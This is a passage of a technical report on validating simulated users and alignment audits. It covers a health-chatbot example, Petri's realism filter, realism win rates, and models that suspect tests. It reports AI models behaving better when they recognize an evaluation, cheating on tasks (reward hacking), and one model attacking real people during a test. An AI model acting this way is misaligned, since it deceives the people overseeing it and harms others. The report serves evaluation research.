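To reduce the drift, the researchers asked each simulated user for more personal details, picked one set of answers at random from the two groups, and added it to the user's description in both. They repeated this several times. The differences shrank for many models but not all, and the measured effect of the agent changed at first and then leveled off. In an experiment with survey questions, adding general details such as income and education increased the drift for several models, and adding details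 specific to the topic then reduced it.

The health chatbot's developer should therefore include in the brief every fact that could change the right advice, such as other medicines, allergies and kidney disease. The simulated patient can still forget to mention them. As a control, the developer can ask patients in both groups about something the brief doesn't specify, such as how many medicines they took last year, and compare the answers.

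### Simulate broadly, then repeat part of it with people

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject area and both easy and hard cases. For the two versions of the health chatbot, this could work as follows:

1. Write down the conclusion to test and the outcome that decides it. Here the question is which version more often tells patients the right next step, as graded by nurses who don't know which version they are reading.
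2. Run both versions on all 1,000 briefs, with simulators from at least two companies. If the simulators disagree about which version is better, the result depends on the simulator.
3. Divide the cases by type, recruit enough real patients for each type, and assign them to the two versions at random. Nurses grade every answer before the patient sees it and correct the dangerous ones.
4. Weight the results by how common each type is among real patients, and compare them with the simulation.

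Suppose 600 real patients take part, 100 for each version and type of case. Among the chatbot's actual users, 60% ask about medicines, 30% have new symptoms and 10% are in distress. The table shows how often the chatbot gave the right next step:

| Type of case | Simulated, version A | Simulated, version B | Real, version A | Real, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 94% | 84% | 86% | 72% |
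| New symptoms | 92% | 82% | 80% | 68% |
| Distress | 90% | 80% | 62% | 70% |
| Weighted average | 93% | 83% | 82% | 71% |

The main conclusion, that version A is better, holds with real patients. Its advantage was about 11 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 19 points, compared with 10 points in the simulation. But both versions did 11 or 12 points worse with real patients than with simulated ones, so the developer should report version A's success rate with real patients, 82%, rather than the simulated 93%.

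For patients in distress, the order is reversed, and version A did 8 points worse. With 100 patients for each version, the interval runs from about −21 to +5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. It would be easy to miss, because distressed patients make up only a tenth of the average and the simulation did not show it. The developer needs data from more real patients in distress before choosing a version for them.

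Each version also gets only 300 patients, the same number as in the pilot. That is too few to compare how often the two versions give dangerous advice.

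## Judging whether alignment tests look like real use

The health chatbot's developer needs realistic patients to predict how real ones will fare. Safety testers need realism for that reason and also because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than with real users. The health chatbot might be careful with an overdose it recognizes as simulated and less careful with a real one.

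This matters most in *alignment audits*, which look for behavior such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, automates these audits with three models. The *auditor* gets a short description of a scenario, called the *seed instruction*, and simulates everything around the *target*, the model being tested. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), sends the user's messages and invents the results of the target's tool use, such as the contents of a file it opens. The *judge* then scores the target's behavior. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

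### The target's view is the one that counts

An alignment audit needs to look real to the model being tested, whether or not it convinces people. A simulated patient might fool every nurse, but the audit may still fail if the chatbot being tested detects a pattern in the wording that no nurse would see. The audit may also work with a patient the nurses find absurd, if the chatbot doesn't detect the problem. A language model can therefore be the right judge of realism, and its ratings don't have to agree with those of human raters. The usual advice to pick a judge from an unrelated model family may not apply either, because a judge related to the target is more likely to detect what the target would.

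Even the target isn't a perfect judge of what it noticed during the audit. As the target, it reads one conversation as it unfolds, and nobody asks whether it is a test. As the judge, it reads the finished transcript with instructions to look for signs of a test. Its verdict shows whether it *can* recognize the test, not whether it did. Researchers therefore use several measures:

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
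|---|---|---|
| Voiced suspicion | A judge searches the target's reasoning and messages for remarks about being tested | Suspicion that the target doesn't write down |
| Realism rating | A judge reads one transcript and rates it from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real) | Whether real transcripts would score any higher |
| Realism win rate | A judge reads a test transcript and a real one, and picks the more realistic | Whether the target suspected anything at the time |
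| Internal readouts | Researchers look for signs of test awareness in the target's internal activity | Signs that their tools don't detect |

### Petri's realism filter

Petri's *realism filter* checks what the auditor writes before the target sees it. Meridian Labs' *Approvals*, a page of the tool's documentation, describes the process:

1. The auditor drafts a user message, a tool result or a system prompt.
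2. A model reads the draft along with the conversation so far, the target's tools and the seed instruction, and scores the draft's realism from 0 to 1.
3. If the score is at least 0.6, the draft goes to the target. Otherwise the auditor learns what gave the test away and tries again.

Common giveaways include placeholder names such as John Doe, suspiciously round numbers and content that is too tidy.

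Unless the team chooses another model for the filter, the auditor's own model scores the drafts, and it may overlook unrealistic habits in its own writing. When the filter fails to produce a valid score, it approves the draft by default, so a team should count how often that happens.

Some clues that a scenario is a test have to stay. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Environment-driven* suspicion comes from poor simulation, such as a tool result that contradicts an earlier one. *Task-driven* suspicion comes from the situation itself. For example, an audit of whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give it that authority, even if this looks odd.

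Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested the filter together with seed instructions rewritten with more concrete detail. On Claude models, the combination reduced voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%, versus 37.2% for the filter alone and 21.7% for the new instructions alone. These are relative reductions, so a model that had voiced suspicion in 40% of audits would still do so in about 21%. Anthropic also used voiced suspicion to guide the rewriting, and had no concrete evidence of how much unvoiced suspicion fell.

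As a side effect of the changes, several targets took less initiative, apparently because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more mundane material, and some targets missed them. A team that makes an audit more realistic and sees less misbehavior therefore has to check whether the target noticed the opportunity.

### From 4.6% to 32.8%

Souly and colleagues gave models one real and one simulated transcript in random order and asked which was more likely to come from a test. The real transcripts were AISI staff's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. When the simulated sessions covered the same everyday tasks, the models were close to chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. When they gave the tested model a chance to sabotage safety research, the judging models recognized them much more often, and their explanations often mentioned the high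 stakes.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, turned this kind of comparison into a score for each audit:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic / all pairs

A win rate of 0% means the judge identifies the test every time, and 50% means it does no better than guessing. A 50% result here is ambiguous in the same ways as any other 50% win rate.

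They applied it to audits for *reward hacking*, or cheating to get a good result on a task. In each of five scenarios, a user asked the target to fix a program without changing its tests, one of which was impossible to pass. They ran ten audits per scenario and compared the transcripts with real Claude Code sessions. With ordinary Petri, the average realism win rate was 4.6%. When the auditor could use a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the rate rose to 32.8%.

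The judge's explanations suggest why. In separate reward-hacking audits with a more general seed instruction, the judge called the test transcript "too clean" much less often when the auditor had the real material. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to track.

The greater realism did not significantly change how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated. This is only weak evidence that realism makes no difference. If the target cheated in about half of the audits, a comparison of 50 audits with 50 others has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so it could easily miss a change of 10 points. The judge also mistook the test for real use in only 32.8% of the pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

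Real material helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In an audit where the target learned it would be shut down, the win rate stayed near 0% even with the library. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library as well raised it to 19.3%.

Kissane and colleagues also had the judge compare real transcripts with each other, to see how it treats unusual but real situations. Sonnet 4.5 consistently ranked real chats with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. The win rate of a high-stakes audit should therefore be compared with that of real high-stakes chats, rather than with 50%. For example, if real conversations about overdoses win 25% of their comparisons with everyday chats, a simulated one that wins 20% against the same chats is almost as convincing to this judge as a real one.

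The comparison transcripts also limit the result. The researchers used sets of only 25 to 30, and all the coding sessions came from one person. They also tried asking the judge to find one test among many real transcripts, but dropped this partly because the judge could pick whichever transcript differed most from the rest. For example, most of the real chats they used were short, so a long transcript stood out even though many real conversations are long.

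### Better messages and more computing time

Simulated users may give a test away by how they write, so researchers in one experiment gave the auditor a tool for writing user messages, built on a model exposed to many real ones. The win rate of the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, but the win rate of the whole audit did not improve.

In its explanations, the judge flagged unrealistic user behavior in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%, but it still often flagged the harmful subject and a story that unfolded too neatly. It also flagged harmful subjects in real chats but hardly ever a neat story, so the neat story is more useful to fix. For the health chatbot, a simulated patient can type exactly like a real one and still give the test away by getting steadily worse from message to message.

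Another approach uses more computing time at every step. The auditor drafts an action, the target comments on how realistic it is, the auditor revises it, and the target chooses the more realistic version. Several rounds of this roughly tripled the win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and voiced suspicion fell by about half. Each further gain in realism required a much larger increase in computing, and the win rate stayed below 50%.

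In these experiments, the target model helped choose the actions and also judged the final win rate. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to that model's judgments, as when a simulator trains against its own judge. Initial trials with other judges also showed improvement, so this is less likely to explain the whole gain.

With more realistic audits, scores for concerning behavior rose slightly for the two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5. Using a similar amount of computing on longer audits with more attempts uncovered more concerning behavior, but those audits were less realistic. The better option depends on whether a team wants to find as many failures as possible or learn how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

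Dish, an add-on to Petri for coding agents, avoids part of the simulation by running the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in real use. This raised the win rate for all five models in the study, and combining it with repeated revision raised it further. With Dish alone, however, the targets voiced suspicion about as often as before, so an audit can become more realistic by one measure but not by the other.

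### When the order decides

In the spring of 2026, researchers tested the realism win rate itself. They showed each pair of transcripts in both orders, and two judges ranked the test as more realistic more often when it came second. The judges also rated each transcript alone from 0 to 10, and the researchers worked out what win rate those ratings would imply:

| Judge | Difference between the two orders | Win rate, averaged over both orders | Win rate implied by the ratings |
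|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 to 43 points | 28% to 45% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 to 9 points | 4% to 7% | 0% |

When Sonnet 4.5 read the transcripts one at a time, it gave every test a lower average realism rating than every real conversation, so the implied win rate is 0%. A team that used only Sonnet 4.5's pairwise verdicts might have thought its audits were almost indistinguishable from real use.

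Position bias explains a good part of this conflict. Suppose a judge always recognizes the test when it comes first but misses it in 40% of pairs when it comes second. The average win rate is (0% + 40%) / 2 = 20%, even though the judge never prefers the test in both orders of the same pair. In general, the average includes at least half of the difference between the two orders. For Sonnet 4.5, that is 15 to 22 points of its 28% to 45% win rate. For Opus 4.5, it is about 4 points, which is most of its win rate.

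The rest of the conflict is harder to explain. The judges may become less certain when they see a second transcript. The single ratings are worth taking seriously because a target model sees only its own conversation. But Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests, so single ratings also need real transcripts as a baseline.

The study used only ten test transcripts from two kinds of scenario, ten real conversations, and two judges from the same company. Each judge made 300 comparisons per scenario, but these covered only 50 different pairs. The percentages could change a lot with other material, although the order effect appeared for both judges in both scenarios.

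These results cast doubt on the level of 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues reported, because their judge was also Sonnet 4.5. The increase from 4.6% is more reliable, since the judge recognized nearly every test at first and far fewer with real material. But a stronger judge may still recognize the tests. When the researchers used the same library to produce audits about shutdown and oversight, Opus 4.5 recognized the test in all 50 comparisons of a pilot run, even when the test was in the position it favored. Those scenarios were more suspicious than the reward-hacking ones, so the two results don't contradict each other.

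### How often models suspect a test

Souly and colleagues found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. In December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which covers its tests of newer models before their release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

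The tests differed, so these figures don't measure how fast suspicion has grown. A model may also consider the possibility of a test without believing it. Souly and colleagues observed that models often mentioned a possible test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. Still, if a model raises the possibility in almost every run, a tester can hardly assume that it takes the audit for real use.

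Measured rates of voiced suspicion can also be too low. When the target becomes suspicious, Petri's auditor may return to an earlier point and try again, so the final version of a conversation can contain less suspicion than the whole audit. Souly and colleagues therefore report results separately for the final version and for all versions.

Internal readouts come closer to showing whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

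That estimate is essential, because suspicion makes a test misleading only if it changes what the model does. If a model suspects a test in a share *s* of runs, the audit will find misbehavior at the rate

observed rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs in which it suspects a test and in 10% of the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of an audit's runs, the audit will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%. If it almost never suspects a test in real use, its rate there will be close to 10%. A second model that misbehaves in 2% of runs, whether or not it suspects a test, would have an accurate audit result and be much safer in real use, but it would look worse than the first model in the audit.

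Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed the models' behavior.

In an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the test. Newer models behaved better in later experiments. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the reason was better training or awareness of the evaluation. Testers can't settle this with a realism score alone. They would have to vary the realism of the same scenario and see whether the newer models' behavior changed.

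### Reading a high score and a low one

A high realism win rate shows that one judge, told to look for a test, often couldn't tell the audit's transcripts from one set of real ones. If the target is the judge, or is no better than the judge at spotting tests, it probably couldn't have relied on obvious giveaways either. The result no longer applies when a stronger model becomes the target. The win rate also doesn't measure whether the scenario gave the target a real chance to misbehave, so an audit can score high and still test very little.

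A low win rate makes good behavior hard to interpret, since the target may have behaved well only because it recognized the test. To find out why the win rate is low, the health chatbot's developer can have the judge compare real overdose conversations with the same everyday chats. If the real ones win about as rarely as the simulated ones, the topic is probably raising the suspicion, and better writing won't help much. Souly and colleagues argue that such a test can still represent real use, as long as the same tasks occur there and raise the same suspicion.

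Bad behavior still counts as evidence when the realism score is low. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A team that discarded every audit with a low realism score would lose this evidence.

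## When a human-likeness score can support a safety conclusion

Suppose the health chatbot's simulated patients all pass the judge, and nurses find harmful answers in 1% of their conversations with the chatbot. Both results describe simulated patients. Before concluding that real patients can use the chatbot without a nurse checking its answers, the developer has to justify every step of the inference from simulated patients to real ones.

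The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed a method for laying out such arguments. Medical educators use it to decide, for example, whether an exam with actors as patients shows that a student is ready to treat real patients. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* explains its four steps: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implications (which this report calls "use").

### Four steps from a transcript to a decision

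| Step | What the developer assumes | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A pass from the judge means that a real patient could have written the lines | Pass rates for real and simulated transcripts, nurses' ratings, edits that should or shouldn't change the score | The judge passes a crude simulator or rejects many real patients |
| Generalization | Other transcripts from the same simulator would score about the same | A random sample of briefs, repeated runs, enough transcripts for each type of patient | The score changes with new briefs or an updated model |
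| Extrapolation | The chatbot does about as well with real patients as with simulated ones | Both groups use the same chatbot, and nurses compare the kinds and rates of failure | Some real patients behave in ways the simulator never produces |
| Use | Acting on the result does more good than harm | A limit on harm set in advance, an estimate of what a mistake would cost, a plan for monitoring | The harm rate could plausibly be above the limit, or the decision affects people the test left out |

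*A contemporary approach to validity arguments* advises researchers to focus on the most questionable assumption. For simulated patients, that is usually extrapolation, which is also the most expensive assumption to test because testing it requires real patients.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that two sound studies may not support a conclusion together, because they differ in what they tested, on whom, under which conditions, when, or with which outcome. A human-likeness study measures whether simulated patients seem real, and a safety study counts harmful answers. To draw a safety conclusion from both, the developer has to show that harmful answers are about as common with real patients as with convincing simulated ones.

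### A reliable safety judge with doubtful patients

The evidence can be uneven, as it is for VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Simulated users talk to a chatbot, and an LLM judge scores the safety of its replies. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians checked 90 of these conversations, covering ten user profiles and three chatbots. Three of six clinicians rated each conversation, and all six worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test.

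The evidence for the safety scores was strong. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the main judge and the clinicians' consensus. But the four judges tested missed 15% to 23% of the cases that clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

The simulated users did less well. On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians gave them an average of 3.43 for how realistically they presented their problems and 2.89 for how they communicated. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and in 53 of the 59 mismatches the user seemed at lower risk than intended. Users disclosed their distress as openly as instructed in only 36.5% of ratings, about the rate expected from guessing among the three levels.

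The disclosure result matters most, because a user who only hints at suicidal thoughts is the hardest for a chatbot to recognize. Bentley and colleagues say the test must include such users systematically. An alpha of 0.81 for the safety scores can't make up for leaving them out. The researchers also warn against treating VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification. They tested an early version with ten profiles, and the current one has 100.

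### What other raters thought

Several other teams have asked clinicians or people with psychology training to rate simulated patients. *TalkDep* (2025) simulated people with depression, and *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) simulated therapy clients who hold back until they trust the therapist. *DIPSY* (2026) and *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) used simulated patients in psychiatric interviews, and *SimAI* (2026) let professionals build their own simulated patients.

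| Study | Raters and material | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| *TalkDep* | 2 clinical psychologists, 12 simulated patients | 3.92 of 5, averaged over seven qualities |
| Sabour and colleagues | 10 people with a psychology background, 20 conversations per simulator | 4.15 of 5 for the new simulator, 2.83 to 3.52 for three older ones |
| *DIPSY* | 3 clinical psychologists, 2 conversations per disorder | 4.46 to 4.61 of 5, depending on the rater |
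| *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance* | 6 clinicians, 16 interviews | "Slightly" realistic for 1 clinician, "moderately" for 4, "very" for 1 |
| *SimAI* | 30 professionals and trainees, who each rated four simulators of a patient they had built | 4.60 of 5 for the best simulator |

These ratings are hard to compare because the questions and patients differed, and a 4.60 means little without ratings of real transcripts. *VERA-MH* (2026), the main paper on the suicide-risk test, also urges caution because clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

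People who do different work may notice different flaws. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), peer supporters talked to a simulated client in distress. One objected, "Real people don't speak in paragraphs," and two found the client unusually cooperative or emotionally stable. The health chatbot's developer should also ask people who have turned to a chatbot in a crisis, because they know what they typed and what they left out.

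Simple counts can reveal similar flaws. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with human actors playing patients with respiratory problems, using the same questions from clinicians. The actors used 1.12 interjections (such as "um" or "well") per turn, and the models used 0.48 to 0.96. Every model also stayed closer to the question than the actors did. Because the actors were imitating patients, real patients may differ from the models more or less than the actors did.

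Companion chatbots raise the same problem. In *Examining Human-Like Behaviors in LLMs*, Kim, Bowler and Gatys simulated users who were socially isolated, thought badly of themselves or trusted AI too much. An LLM judge gave the simulated users' messages 4.33 to 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness. In another check, a model guessed which of four profiles a simulated user had, and was right 92% of the time. This shows that the profiles affected the simulated users' behavior, but real loneliness may be much harder to spot. The researchers say that nobody should take the messages as faithful simulations of real users without further validation.

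### Convincing patients who are too alike

Even if every simulated patient is convincing, the group can be too uniform to test a chatbot properly. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared patients simulated by 17 models with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. Among those with high scores on the PHQ-9, which asks about nine symptoms of depression, 47% to 62% of real people reported every symptom the researchers checked, compared with at least 99% of simulated patients. Across the questionnaires, real people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients. *TalkDep*'s patients, which psychologists had rated well above the midpoint, were also too similar to one another.

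The models were worse at imitating injured students' answers than people who were faking. In one comparison, students pretending to have been injured answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total score. The models did so at most 0.37 times as often.

This uniformity can hide a serious fault in the system under test. Suppose an assessment tool reports that every patient has every symptom. In interviews with simulated patients who were given only a severity of depression, almost every symptom was present, so this useless tool would look nearly perfect. When the researchers gave the simulator real people's symptom profiles, 18.8% of the symptoms were absent. The same tool would then be right 81% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% for the researchers' own tool.

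The brief largely explains the difference. If it specifies only one of four severity levels, it can describe only four kinds of patient, so any other variation has to come from randomness in the model's answers, which was low. Using real symptom profiles restored half to two thirds of the natural variation.

Severe cases can disappear too. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked four inexpensive models to answer questionnaires as people from 120 demographic groups. Of the responses with elevated depression scores, 97.3% satisfied a formal diagnostic rule, so they looked sound individually. Yet the average scores were too high in every group Keough could compare with national data, and none of the 14,400 responses was a severe case. The instructions probably contributed to the lack of severe cases, because they told the models to go by what was statistically likely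 for each group. A developer who asks for "a typical patient with depression" makes the same mistake.

### The missing 5%

Return to the health chatbot, where every simulated patient passes the judge and the harm rate is 1%. Suppose 5% of real patients behave in ways the simulator never produces, such as mentioning an overdose in passing while asking about something else. The chatbot gives these patients harmful answers 20% of the time. If the simulation is right about everyone else, the true harm rate is

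0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.95% + 1.00% = 1.95%

The true rate is almost twice the simulated one, and just over half of the harmed patients belong to the missing 5%. Running more simulated conversations or calibrating the judge would not correct this error, because neither adds the missing patients.

The developer usually won't know the 20%, but can still work out a limit. If a share *u* of real patients is missing from the simulation and the harm rate for the others is *h*, the overall harm rate lies between

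(1 − u) × h and (1 − u) × h + u

The lower end of the range is the harm rate if none of the missing patients come to harm, and the upper end is the rate if all of them do. With *u* at 5% and *h* at 1%, the range is 0.95% to 5.95%. To keep the upper end below 2%, the developer has to show that the simulation misses no more than about 1% of patients.

The 300 pilot conversations are just enough for that, if every one of them has a close counterpart in the simulation. When none of *n* randomly chosen cases has a feature, we can be 95% confident that less than about 3/*n* of all cases have it, which is 1% for 300 conversations. A single unmatched conversation would raise the limit to about 1.6%. But the calculation assumes that the pilot patients resemble future users, and someone in crisis is unlikely to sign up for a pilot.

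The developer also needs a way to decide what counts as a counterpart. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, had a language model describe how the user behaved in each conversation, then sorted similar descriptions into 500 groups. A group with many real users and few simulated ones represents behavior that the simulator produces too rarely, and the reverse represents behavior that it produces too often.

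One study compared 24 simulators with 5,000 real coding conversations and 5,000 real writing conversations. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, two sets of real users were 0.028 apart on coding, while the best simulator was 0.246 from real users. The method can find common differences between simulated and real users, but it may overlook rare ones. A behavior found in one of every 1,000 real users would appear only five times in 5,000 conversations, so it would probably be grouped with a more common one.

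Real users differ from one another by chance, so a small gap between simulated and real users isn't necessarily a fault. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) therefore scores groups of real users against other real users, and sets the cut-off for simulated users at the score that only 2.5% of these groups fall below.

### How a realism filter removes real patients

If the developer adds the missing patients to the simulation, the judge may reject them. When asked whether a patient seems real, it may rate how typical the patient is, and someone who mentions an overdose in passing isn't typical. As noted earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked real chats with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions.

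A judge should weigh a behavior by how much more common it is in one group than in the other, not by how rare it is overall. Suppose one real patient in 1,000 jokes about an overdose, but only one simulated patient in 10,000 does. The joke is rare in both groups, but it is ten times as common among real patients, so a good judge should count it as evidence that the patient is real.

Say 50 of 1,000 simulated patients now behave in the rare way. The judge accepts 90% of the ordinary patients but only 20% of the rare ones, and the developer discards everyone it rejects:

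| | Ordinary patients | Rare patients | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 950 | 50 | 1.95% |
| After filtering | 855 | 10 | 1.22% |

The filter has removed 40 of the 50 patients that the developer added to fix the simulation. The judge rates the remaining patients as more realistic, and the chatbot looks safer than it is.

The developer can check for this by having the judge score real pilot patients, as Hathidara and colleagues do with real users in MirrorBench. The developer should report the pass rate for distressed patients separately. Nurses should then review the simulated patients that the judge rejects, without knowing whether the chatbot's answers were harmful. They should remove a patient only for something impossible, such as knowing a test result before taking the test, and keep patients whose behavior is only unusual.

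Simulating rare patients at far above their share of the population also helps. With 1,000 of them instead of 50, the developer can measure their harm rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. That rate can then be given a weight of 5% in the overall harm rate, but the 5% has to come from data on real patients.

### Conclusions in order of difficulty

The evidence a developer needs depends on the conclusion. This table runs from the least demanding to the most:

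| Conclusion | What the developer has to show | What the human-likeness score can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| This simulator is unrealistic | The judge can tell its patients from real ones by how they behave | It can be enough |
| Simulator A is more realistic than simulator B | The judge makes similar errors on both, and people agree with the order | It can be the main evidence, with a human check |
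| Chatbot version A is safer than version B | The order holds with different simulators and with a sample of real patients | It can help choose the simulators |
| The chatbot harms 1% of patients | The simulation covers real behavior in the right proportions and produces the same failures | Very little |
| The chatbot is safe | The highest plausible harm rate for real patients, including rare groups, is below a limit set in advance | Almost nothing |

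*Rejecting a simulator* is easiest because one clear difference from real behavior is enough. The developer only has to make sure that the judge isn't responding to something irrelevant, such as a timestamp. An unrealistic simulator can still expose real faults in a chatbot, but the developer can't say that the simulated patients behave like real ones.

*Comparing simulators* already requires human raters. In Sabour and colleagues' study, a GPT-5.4 judge's realism scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with those of human raters. The study also tested a simulator without the steps for working out how the client feels, behaves and resists. On all five qualities, the judge rated this reduced version higher than the full one, while people rated it lower. For realism, the judge gave the reduced version 3.92 and the full version 3.85, while people gave them 3.55 and 4.15. A team that relied on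 the judge would have removed the steps that made the clients seem more realistic to people.

*Comparing chatbots* can work even if the simulation gets both harm rates wrong, as long as the errors are similar. But patients missing from the simulation can still reverse the ranking. Suppose they make up 5% of all patients, and version A harms 1% of ordinary patients and 20% of the missing ones, while version B harms 1.5% and 5%. Version A looks safer in the simulation, but the true rates are 1.95% for A and about 1.68% for B. A deliberately bad chatbot is a useful control. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a test of AI therapists that can include one that dismisses patients' feelings and ignores good practice. A simulation that doesn't rank such a chatbot last can't be trusted to compare two good ones.

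*Estimating a harm rate* also depends on how accurate the grader is. If a safety judge misses 20% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, an observed rate of 1% means a true rate of 1.25%, before any correction for the missing patients.

The claim that a system is safe requires the most evidence because it covers everyone who will use the system. To show that the harm rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 conversations with real patients, even if none of them came to harm. Somebody also has to decide whether 0.1% is acceptable, which no measurement can settle. A single conversation can be enough to show that a chatbot is *unsafe*, if clinicians agree that its answer could kill someone who typed the same thing.

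If the evidence doesn't support a safety claim, the developer should narrow the claim until it does, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends for machine-learning benchmarks. For example, the developer can defend the narrower claim that version A gave fewer harmful answers to simulated adults asking about common medicines.

### What an imperfect judge is good for

A developer can afford to repeat a simulated test after every update, even with an imperfect judge. *VERA-MH* recommends 200 conversations per test and puts the cost of testing one system at about $220. Clinicians can then read any alarming answers themselves.

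An early warning doesn't need an accurate harm rate, only one that is stable enough to show a change. Suppose the chatbot normally gives harmful answers in 1% of simulated conversations, and an update raises this to 4%. In 200 conversations, the developer would expect two harmful answers before the update and eight after it. An alarm that goes off at six or more would catch about 80% of such updates, with a false alarm in fewer than 2% of normal runs. (This treats the conversations as independent. Repeated conversations with the same simulated patient make the alarm somewhat less reliable.)

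A developer learns much less when the test finds no problem than when it finds one. The update may have harmed only patients that the simulation leaves out. Results can also improve because developers have tuned their chatbots to the test. VERA-MH generates new conversations for each test, but its 100 profiles are public and fixed, and the paper acknowledges that developers could overfit to them. A team should therefore keep some profiles secret and add new ones whenever real use reveals a failure that the simulation missed.

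### A one-page reporting template

The template below is for reporting results, after the team has defined "human-like" and run the tests. The form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) is a good starting point for the human ratings. It has separate questions about faithfulness to the case, communication, emotion and disclosure, and raters can answer "cannot judge".

| Item | What to report |
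|---|---|
| Conclusion | One sentence, and which of the five types of conclusion it is |
| Not covered | Groups, languages, topics and uses that the test left out |
| System tested | Exact version, instructions and dates |
| Simulator | Exact version, full instructions, where the briefs came from |
| Real comparison group | Who they were, how the team recruited them, who could not or would not take part |
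| Judge | Exact version, full prompt, form of verdict, any relation to the simulator's model family |
| Judge's results | Pass rates for real and simulated people, overall and for distressed users, with the number of each |
| Human raters | Number, background, instructions, agreement with one another, ratings of real transcripts |
| Missing behavior | Share of real conversations with no simulated counterpart, with its upper limit |
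| Exclusions | How many simulated users the team removed, why, and the harm rate with and without them |
| Harm | Who graded the answers, how many harmful ones they are likely to miss, rates by type of user with intervals |
| Real outcomes | The same harm rates for real users, or "not measured" |
| Weakest step | Scoring, generalization, extrapolation or use, and why |
| Expiry | Which changes to the system, simulator, judge or users require a new test |
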